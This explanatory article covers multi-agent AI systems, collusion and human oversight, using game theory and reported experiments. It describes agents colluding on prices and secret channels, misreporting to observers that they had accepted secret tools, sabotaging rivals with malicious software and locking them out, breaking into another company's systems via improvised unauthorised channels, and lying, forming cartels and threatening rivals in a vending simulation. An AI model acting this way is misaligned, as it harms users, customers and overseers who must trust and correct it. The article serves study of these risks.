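# Cooperative and Adversarial Multi-Agent AI Systems and Human Oversight

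## Agents, principals and human oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Several agents form a multi-agent system when they affect one another's work, whether or not anyone designed them to. Developers build some of these systems so that the agents help one another, and others so that one agent checks or argues against another. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, do not yet know which design is safer for the people who rely on the agents.

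Most of the agents now entering offices run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes the loop that turns such a model into an agent. The model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software turns the plan into an action such as running a command, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next round. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent. The loop matters for safety because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone reads its final answer, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

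### One engineer, three agents

In a software team, one agent might write code, a second review it, and a third deploy it for customers to use. The engineer who answers for the result is the agents' principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent is supposed to act. If the deploying agent belonged to a cloud company with its own interests, there would be a second principal, and somebody would have to reconcile the two principals' interests. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call the relation between an agent and its principal a "vertical" problem and the reconciling of several principals a "horizontal" one.

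The engineer may not deal with all three agents herself. Coding tools often put an orchestrator between her and them, an agent that splits up the job and assigns the parts to subagents. She then gives one instruction and reads one report. This is convenient, but Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor that receiving agents tend to assume a request from further up the chain already has approval. An instruction the engineer never gave can therefore reach the deployer as if it came from her.

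Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies up to mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding. Coding tools do start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel, and one person can direct a large team of them.

The three agents may also be less separate than their jobs suggest. They could be instances of the same model, each running with its own instructions and working text, or they could come from different families of models that were trained separately. Human organisations separate duties so that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action, and Reid and colleagues would apply the same practice to agents rather than reinvent it. If all three agents are instances of one model, though, the separation is partly in name only, because a flaw that leads the writer to miss a bug may lead the reviewer to miss it too. Mixing models should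 help, but models can also share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance if the questions allowed only a few possible answers.

### Rewards, payoffs and equilibrium

Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other participants' choices. It gives each participant a payoff, a number that ranks the possible outcomes from that participant's point of view. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the two fields often describe identical structures under different names, and identifies where the structures differ.

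Suppose the engineer scores the writer and the reviewer separately, and each can work carefully or quickly. Each starts with one point. An agent that works carefully loses one point for the extra time and adds two to the other agent's score, because clean code is easier to review and precise comments spare the writer a second attempt. Each cell below lists the writer's score first.

| | Reviewer careful | Reviewer quick |
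|---|---|---|
| **Writer careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Writer quick** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A quick writer gets 3 points instead of 2 if the reviewer is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the reviewer is quick. The writer therefore does better by being quick in either case, and the same is true of the reviewer. Both end up in the bottom right-hand cell with one point each, although they would have got two each if both had been careful. That cell is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. The numbers are from the Prisoner's Dilemma in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Other games have several equilibria. On a road without rules, everyone keeping left is one and everyone keeping right is another, and we can't tell from the definition alone which of them drivers will reach.

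The engineer can change the outcome by changing only the scoring. If she gives each agent the sum of the two scores, the cells, read row by row, become 4, 3, 3 and 2 for both agents. Each agent now scores higher by working carefully, whatever the other does. This is a common-payoff setting. If she instead gives each agent its own score minus the other's, the writer's results become 0, −3, 3 and 0, the reviewer's are the same with the signs reversed, and both agents go back to working quickly. This is a zero-sum setting, and in this case the rivalry does not benefit her. The original table is a mixed-motive setting because each agent gains when the other works carefully, but also gains by leaving the careful work to the other.

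In symbols, write *a* for the combination of choices that all the agents make and *R*ᵢ(*a*) for the reward of agent *i*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the conditions:

- common-payoff: *R*ᵢ(*a*) = *R*ⱼ(*a*) for every pair of agents and every *a*
- zero-sum: the rewards of all agents add up to zero for every *a*
- general-sum: no restriction on the rewards, which leaves room for mixed motives

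Dafoe and colleagues point out that pure conflict occurs almost only between two agents, because adding a third usually gives some pair of them something to gain by cooperating, if only against the remaining one. An engineer who sets a reviewer agent against a writer agent and then adds a deployer has probably created a mixed-motive group. Giving all the agents a common payoff creates a different problem, which researchers call credit assignment. When all three receive the same score, it is hard to tell which of them earned it, and an agent that works carelessly scores as well as the others who repaired its work.

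The table is also a simplification, because an agent at work usually collects no reward. It received its rewards earlier, in training, and the table predicts its behaviour only as far as its training and instructions lead it to act as if it were collecting those points. The table also leaves out the engineer's payoffs. If she rewards all three agents for every task they finish, their interests match one another's but conflict with hers when a fast, bad release would benefit the whole team.

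### Reward, role and disposition

The words "cooperative" and "adversarial" can describe how agents earn reward, what role someone has given them, or how they tend to behave. An agent can easily be cooperative in one sense and adversarial in another. For example, the reviewer may have a fully cooperative reward, having scored well in training whenever the whole team's code worked. Its role can still be adversarial if the engineer instructs it to look for reasons to reject every change. This role is compatible with its reward because finding faults in the writer's code helps the team produce code that works.

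Designers have the least direct control over disposition. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias in language models, which developers train to be agreeable to users. Among other agents, the same tendency makes a model more likely to adopt whatever the group appears to have concluded, right or wrong. A reviewer told to find faults may therefore approve faulty code because the other agents seem satisfied with it. Agents can also be disposed toward conflict. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) names vengefulness and a bias toward zero-sum thinking as tendencies that developers might reduce by changing the training data or process. Reward and disposition are not entirely separate. In some experiments the survey cites, researchers gave simple learning agents a built-in aversion to unequal outcomes, and cooperation improved.

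In a cooperative system, the designers train, reward or instruct the agents to advance a shared goal. In an adversarial system, the designers reward or instruct some agents to find fault with others. Both definitions describe what the designers do, and how the agents then behave has to be measured. A system can be both cooperative and adversarial, as the engineer's team is when the reviewer shares the team's reward and looks for faults.

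### Seeing, understanding, deciding and being obeyed

Human oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it, and correct or stop it in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from it what overseers need: the power to change the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and fitting intentions. Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents, and their paper *The Oversight Fallacy* gives an overlapping list of knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

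Agents can produce so much text that people cannot see what they are doing. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents, including an orchestrator, a coder and an executor. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages while working on the question, producing a log of 7,230 words.

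An engineer who reads every word may still not understand what happened. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly was close to the average by chance, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team caught the error only by reviewing the agent's steps.

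Deciding takes time, attention and a willingness to say no. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The engineer is not much better off if the reviewer has been right for months and customers are waiting for the release. People who work with automated systems tend to accept the output instead of checking it themselves, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

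Of the four, being obeyed seems the simplest when there is only one agent. If the stop button does nothing, the engineer is only a spectator, and Sterz and colleagues do not count a spectator as an effective overseer. With several agents, it is less clear what has to stop. If she halts the writer while the deployer is still acting on the writer's last message, she has stopped one agent but not the effects of what it sent. The EU's AI Act sets out similar abilities for overseers of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

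Passi and Singh found that builders tend to give users ways to intervene but neglect other parts of oversight, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent did. They warn that users then become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for a failure they had no real means to prevent. An engineer who is responsible for three agents but cannot follow what any of them is doing is in that position.

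### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how much the agents' objectives overlap.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues gave two language models extra training on driving rules, one on the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Each model followed its own rules correctly, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. More generally, Garrido-Merchán explains that when several combinations of actions are equally good, a central planner can pick any one of them, but agents that choose separately may each pick their part of a different combination.

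In this taxonomy, conflict is any case in which agents with partly different objectives reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. The agents need not be hostile. One example is the outcome in which the writer and the reviewer both worked quickly and earned one point each. Another would be a town in which every AI assistant books a table at every restaurant and later cancels most of them.

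Collusion is cooperation between agents that harms their principals or others the system was meant to serve or protect. Distinguishing it from ordinary teamwork takes some care. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to keep prices high at drivers' expense.

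Reid and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents become better at communicating. In one study they cite, it accounted for roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems, including cases where an agent did not ask for information it lacked. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents can pursue more effectively.

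The engineer would notice some of these failures more easily than others. Miscoordination often causes a visible fault, as when a release fails because the deployer looks for a file that the writer has renamed. If the writer and the reviewer collude, the release goes ahead with an approval and nothing in the log looks wrong. Training the agents to work together better should reduce the failed releases, but it might make collusion easier. Setting the reviewer against the writer guards against collusion only while the reviewer keeps to its role. Which arrangement makes it easier for the engineer to notice and correct a failure?

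## When cooperation between agents becomes collusion

The engineer needs to know what counts as collusion before she can watch for it. She wants her writer and reviewer agents to cooperate, but cooperation that harms her can look just like the helpful kind. In both cases the agents exchange messages, divide the work and accept each other's results. Cooperation becomes collusion when it harms the agents' principals or others the system was meant to serve or protect. Many definitions also require that the agents hide what they are doing, agree on it, or intend the harm.

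### Harm, concealment, agreement and intent

Suppose the writer tells the reviewer that the tests finish sooner if they run in parallel, and both start running them that way. The engineer's instructions did not mention this shortcut, but it is not collusion, because nobody is worse off. Her agents would also be much less useful if she forbade everything she had not thought of. Now suppose the shortcut is to reuse yesterday's test results, and a bug reaches customers. Because this shortcut causes harm, whether it counts as collusion depends on the other conditions.

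It also matters who suffers the harm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion as agents cooperating "in an undesired manner", but doesn't specify who must find it undesired. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general game-theoretic definition, which *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) restates. In that restatement, one way of acting is weakly collusive compared with another if at least two agents, the colluders, each expect a higher reward from it and at least one other agent, the victim, expects a lower one. It is strongly collusive if both ways of acting are also Nash equilibria.

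That definition is too broad for the engineer's purposes. Two agents that design a better product together would be colluding against any rival whose sales fall. The words "meant to serve or protect" exclude this case, since a market is not meant to protect sellers from better products. But they also require somebody to judge who deserves protection, which no measurement can settle.

Secrecy is not part of what makes collusion harmful, though some definitions require it. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines it almost identically. But the German petrol stations whose software kept margins high posted their prices on roadside signs, and drivers still paid them. Secrecy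 also doesn't prove collusion, since an agent that handles a customer's card details should pass them to the payment agent privately. Concealment is still worth looking for because it makes collusion harder to notice.

Requiring an agreement would exclude even more cases. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined settings in which agents colluded without being instructed to. In one setting, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

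The condition of intent is harder to drop. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) points out that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. But without any such condition, reusing the old test results would be collusion even if both agents believed the results were current. Asking whether the agents would carry on if they had the right information can largely replace the test of intent. If the writer and the reviewer stop reusing old results once they learn that the code has changed, they made a mistake. They are colluding, whatever their internal states, if they continue because it gets their work approved sooner.

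### Matching prices without a message

Two sellers can keep prices high without communicating. Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers of identical goods each set a price and buyers go to the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per unit, charge 14 and share 100 buyers equally. Each earns 50 × 4 = 200. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 takes all 100 buyers and earns 399, so competition should push prices down toward 10. But if the rival sees the cut and matches it at once, the two share the buyers again and earn 199.50 each, so neither gains by undercutting and both can stay at 14.

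*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

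Each of these agents may have served its own principal well, since sellers like high margins. High prices harm buyers whether or not the sellers talked. But sellers that compete fully also end up charging the same price, which is their cost, and Anthropic gives no price levels for the games without a channel, although it calls the result collusion. Prices that match to the penny are therefore weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed price floor. Hiding the board and seeing whether prices fall would be a stronger test.

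### Regret in a small schedule

In a team with one shared goal, collusion should make the team's result worse, and researchers can measure by how much. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, February 2026) builds a framework on this idea. For example, suppose the engineer's three agents share a test server overnight, and each needs one of three slots. The table shows how much each agent's job is worth to her in each slot.

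| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Writer** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Reviewer** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **Deployer** | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The deployer's job loses the most from waiting, so it should go first. If the writer then takes the middle slot and the reviewer the late one, the total is 9 + 4 + 3 = 16, the highest possible. Suppose instead that the writer takes the early slot and the reviewer the middle one, which leaves the deployer with the late one. The total falls to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The difference of 6 is the regret. In symbols, if *F*(*x*) is the team's score for a schedule *x*, and *x*\* is the best schedule:

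regret = *F*(*x*\*) − *F*(*x*)

Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition of two or more agents Δ-collusive if its choices leave the team's score at least Δ below the best possible score, where Δ is positive. The best possible score may be unknown in practice, so they compare the team's score with its score under normal operation. They also calculate each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The coalition advantage is the average shortfall of agents outside the coalition minus the average shortfall of those inside it.

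The writer and the reviewer may have arranged the bad schedule in private to get their own jobs done sooner. Or both may have read an outdated note saying that tonight's release was off, and left the late slot to the deployer in good faith. The schedule is the same in both cases, so the regret is still 6 and the coalition advantage is also unchanged. The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues does not distinguish the two cases either, because in both the writer and the reviewer each gain one point and the deployer loses eight compared with the best schedule.

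Regret can also fail to reveal a coalition. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour themselves without visibly hurting the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that allocated shared supplies, the hospital's regret was no higher than with honest agents, and the coalition usually still gained. Coalitions of departments alone were less successful because they controlled less.

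### Talking about colluding and doing it

Because results alone are ambiguous, Colosseum also uses a language model to read the agents' messages and rate the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. The model's ratings agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single human's did.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues compared teams that had only a public channel with identical teams in which two randomly picked agents also had a private one. Nobody told the two agents to collude. Across 19 models, the private channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Average coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

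Even the change in what the agents say is modest. On the most general of the three rating scales, a 1 means very weak hints and a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one message that the researchers present as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent says which task it will take, suggests what its partner might do and proposes to avoid duplicates, which most engineers would call planning. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of simply having another channel.

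One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did show an effect on actions. Across 50 pairs of runs, coalition advantage increased by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model for the longer test because its first result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory.

When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their own joint reward, the agents' messages became much more incriminating. The rating rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models, and coalition advantage also rose in 15. Some agents planned to collude but failed, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they chose first and better tasks were still available. An incriminating message is therefore a reason for engineers to check what the agents did next, but the absence of such messages does not show that the agents didn't collude. Nakamura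 and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking claims against shared records both reduced collusion.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

Colosseum gives agents a private channel without asking them, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents a tool and recorded whether they accepted it. The tool was either a private channel or private strategic advice, and the offer described it as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too. The agents played two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about the cards they put down and can challenge the previous player's claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

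Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer, but when a neutral description left out the unfairness and kept the channel just as private, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also accepted every neutral offer of the channel when the prompt did not mention an observer. Someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to label the tool unfair, so refusals of the labelled offer are weak evidence of how a model would act in practice.

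Some agents later denied having accepted the secret tools. Claude Sonnet 5 did so every time the observer could see its report but not the record. It also denied accepting some fair tools, so its denials were not specific to collusion. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools less often, and never denied accepting fair ones.

An agent that accepts a secret tool has not yet harmed anyone, so Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models keep playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, the private channel cut the partners' rate of challenges from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the partners' average did not clearly change, going from 6.79 to 5.87, but the other two players' average fell from 5.54 to 0.32. Zeng and Rudzicz apply a definition that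 requires every colluder to gain, comparing cumulative scores with those from games without tools. Cleanup does not clearly meet that definition. The engineer's definition covers both games if the rules were meant to protect the other players.

The agents may have accepted the secret advice only out of obedience, since the offer came from the game's designer and the instructions told them to maximise their scores. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this. Without the instruction to maximise, all eight models with downloadable weights gave the same answers as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the advice fell from 100% to 14%. Removing the designer from the offer made little difference for most models. However, players of a bluffing game expect others to seek an advantage, and whether agents would accept such offers at work remains untested.

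The damage was limited because an alliance required a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret advice, but in 97% of cases it picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. Mixing models may therefore help the engineer for reasons unrelated to the models' skill, as long as at least one of them refuses.

### When a group acts as one agent

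The partners in Liar's Bar behaved somewhat like one player with two hands of cards. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) sets out when such a description is justified. In this account, a group is a collective agent if treating it as a single agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after somebody changes its circumstances. The members don't need to share a plan or an intention.

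The account compares two models of the same group. In the detailed model, every member makes its own decision. In the simple model, a single decision-maker has one goal. We change something in the detailed model, such as the payoffs, and work out what the members would do. Then we make the corresponding change in the simple model. If the results match for every such change, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group counts as an agent if the decision-maker in the simple model also makes the best choice for its goal in every situation. Its behaviour must vary between situations too, otherwise a rock would count as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

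A group can have a goal that none of its members has. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an actor picks the actions that a critic rates most highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in a simple one-step version, the pair acts like a single agent aiming at the reward.

Agents with the same goal do not necessarily form a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get two points if they both choose 1, one point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. A model that treats the two as one agent leaves out that possibility, so it is not a valid abstraction.

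How a group makes decisions also affects how well its behavior can be predicted by treating it as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this method reduced the error by 89% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9% when one citizen picked at random decided for each country.

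This account suggests that the engineer could investigate the bad schedule by correcting the outdated note and running the night again. If the deployer now gets the early slot, the other two had probably made an honest mistake. If the writer and the reviewer keep the first two slots, they may be acting as one agent that maximises their own two scores, or they may be repeating a habit. She could test this by making the late slot the most valuable one for the reviewer's job, since a coalition would move the reviewer there, while agents repeating a habit would keep the same slots.

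Collective agency is different from collusion, however. A team that always finds the best schedule for the engineer also acts as one agent, and it shares her goal. Sellers that match prices may be easier to predict as separate agents that each pursue their own profit, yet their customers still overpay. The account cannot always identify a group's goal, since different goals can produce the same behaviour. It describes agents whose behaviour has settled, not those still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying it to language-model agents but have not yet done so.

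They prove one result that rules out a collective agent. A group is not an agent if each member's way of choosing stays the same whatever the others do and however circumstances change, provided that the simple model keeps all the information the decisions depend on. The engineer cannot rely on this result because her agents adjust to almost everything they read, including one another's messages.

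## Does training agents to cooperate make them safer?

After reading about collusion, the engineer might want agents that cooperate less. Many AI safety researchers want agents that cooperate more, because agents that cannot work together also cause harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI agents will increasingly meet other agents.
2. Agents that cannot cooperate waste resources or fight.
3. Training can make agents cooperate.
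4. Agents that cooperate with one another will also respect the people their work affects.

The argument comes mainly from cooperative AI, a research programme that Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020 and that the Cooperative AI Foundation now promotes. Others have reached similar views. An international group of AI safety experts met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, and concluded that agents need cooperative skills for safe outcomes but must also withstand agents that behave badly. Anthropic argues that making models more intelligent, or making each one well behaved, does not by itself produce coordination.

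The last premise has critics within the programme. William Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that cooperative training may make agents more likely to collude on a large scale.

### Whether agents will meet

The claim that agents will interact with each other is partly a forecast. Anthropic considers it plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone knows how to make the interactions between agents go well. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents is still rare outside coding. But agents can also interact without anyone planning it, for instance when two people send agents to change the same code.

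Developers could keep agents apart instead of training them to cooperate, and on some tasks they would lose little. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could share the work and review one another's findings on a forum. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned piece of code alone. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. However, the group used about four times as many tokens, the units in which models process text, and roughly half of its flaws were outside the code assigned to the separate agents. Within that code, both methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

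Isolation can also fail. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents with separate tasks found a way to exchange messages and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Developers who prefer isolation therefore still need to consider how agents will behave if they communicate.

### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on what agents do when their instructions conflict. The company ran three copies of the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The program could end up in only one language, so the agents could not all succeed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

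All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work with increasingly aggressive malicious software, and some shut their rivals out of the machine altogether. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- force: one agent locked the others out
- passivity: all but one agent refused to take part
- truce: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict
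- no settlement

With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

Counting only the final outcome misses some of the harm. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and only later restored the others' access. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly. Agents can also reach a truce without a person making the decision. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' instructions.

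The experiment is good evidence that agents with incompatible goals may fight, but weaker evidence that cooperative training makes agents safer. The models differ in many ways, so the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 could come from general ability, practice at teamwork or training to ask before doing damage. Each episode also involved copies of a single model, and Mythos 5 might reach a truce less easily with a more stubborn model.

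The agents most needed somebody to choose the language. Even an agent with no special talent for cooperation would have done well here if it had noticed that someone else was rewriting the program, stopped, and asked its user what to do.

### A shared job queue

Agents can also waste resources without any hostility. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

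An agent can repeat a request with almost no effort, and doing so may get its job in ahead of someone else's. If every agent reasons this way, repeat requests overload the queue. Anthropic thinks AI agents are especially prone to this because copies of a model tend to act alike in similar situations, whereas people would try a wider range of things. Communication does not always help. For example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where Anthropic's agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and made the selfish choice at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

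Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules for the queue. The system's operator could also limit how often each agent may ask, as many websites do, which would work even with uncooperative agents. The 2.4 million figure comes from one run, so it shows how bad the waste can get but not how often it happens. To find out how much cooperative training helps, researchers would need to compare agents with and without it on the same queue.

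### Teaching agents to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents together, offers a direct way to teach cooperation, because the developer can reward each agent partly for the others' success. In the engineer's table of careful and quick work, an agent that worked carefully lost one point and added two to the other agent's score. Suppose that in training each agent receives its own score plus a fraction *w* of the other's:

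reward = own score + *w* × other agent's score

Working carefully now changes an agent's reward by −1 + 2*w*, whatever the other agent does, so training favours careful work when *w* is greater than ½. The common-payoff case is *w* = 1, and the zero-sum case is *w* = −1, where careful work lowers an agent's reward by three points.

The experiments that gave simple learning agents an aversion to unequal outcomes showed that such agents respond to changes of this kind. The experts who met in Singapore agreed that research shows developers can train systems to cooperate more reliably, but they judged that these techniques have not yet reached frontier systems, the most capable AI models.

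One obstacle is that most work, unlike a game, has no built-in score. To use the formula, a developer must know how well the other agent did by that agent's own standards. Within her own team, the engineer can define both scores herself. If the deployer belongs to a cloud company, she would need to know what that company wants, and the company may not want to tell her.

Frontier developers already train a narrower kind of cooperation. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI explains that its models learn to hand parts of a task to subagents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. These agents work on the same task for the same principal, so they get little practice dealing with agents that serve someone else.

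Telling agents to cooperate may not be enough. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together. It told some groups only to form teams, assigned types of team to others, and put one agent in charge of each remaining group. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model had more effect on how the agents worked together. In a group of 80, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but left most unfinished. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent stayed out of the others' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high completion rate while also doing real work on shared files.

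### Deference to other agents

The main objection is that agents can be very good at cooperating with each other but bad at cooperating with their principals or anyone else their work affects. In a study on its alignment blog, Anthropic found that teams of agents working toward a common goal reached solutions that were more effective but less ethical. According to Anderson's summary of the research, these teams often behaved less ethically than the same model would have as a single agent.

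This could happen, for example, when a subagent is rewarded for completing tasks sent by an orchestrator. The subagent might learn to do whatever other agents ask, or to do what they ask only when they act for its principal. Both rules earn the same reward as long as every request in training is legitimate. They lead to different behavior only when an agent makes a request it has no authority to make, so if training never includes such requests, the reward does not favor the narrower rule.

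Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important role in making its agents defer to other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI makes a narrower claim, about communication. In rare cases during training, agents without the collaboration tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, where working with other agents helped. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as a separate problem.

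This evidence comes from looking back through the models' written reasoning. Training a similar model without the collaboration tool would be a stronger test, since reward hacking and apparently impossible tasks also contributed to the incident. Anderson notes that agents from Anthropic have also coordinated without permission, though he considers that case less serious. He wants to know whether Anthropic uses similar subagent training. If subagent training explains most of the behaviour, he would worry less than if agents had learned to coordinate as a general way of getting high scores.

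Defenders of cooperative training could reply that a subagent that obeys everyone has learned obedience rather than cooperation, since a good colleague refuses improper requests. This is a fair point, but it makes training harder because the agent must also learn when to trust other agents.

Training an agent to doubt its colleagues would protect it from one that lies, but could also make it ignore the only one that knows the decisive fact. Two of Anthropic's experiments illustrate these risks. In one, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. In the other, groups of four agents had to pick the better of two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members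 favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

OpenAI is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. But Anthropic's experience suggests that training agents to be wary of one another also has risks.

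### Lying and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench is a simulation from the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average when it played alone, and that in the Arena it formed a cartel to fix prices.

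According to Anderson, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic began training it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed the misconduct to this training and to training on business tasks. Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left such training out of Opus 4.8.

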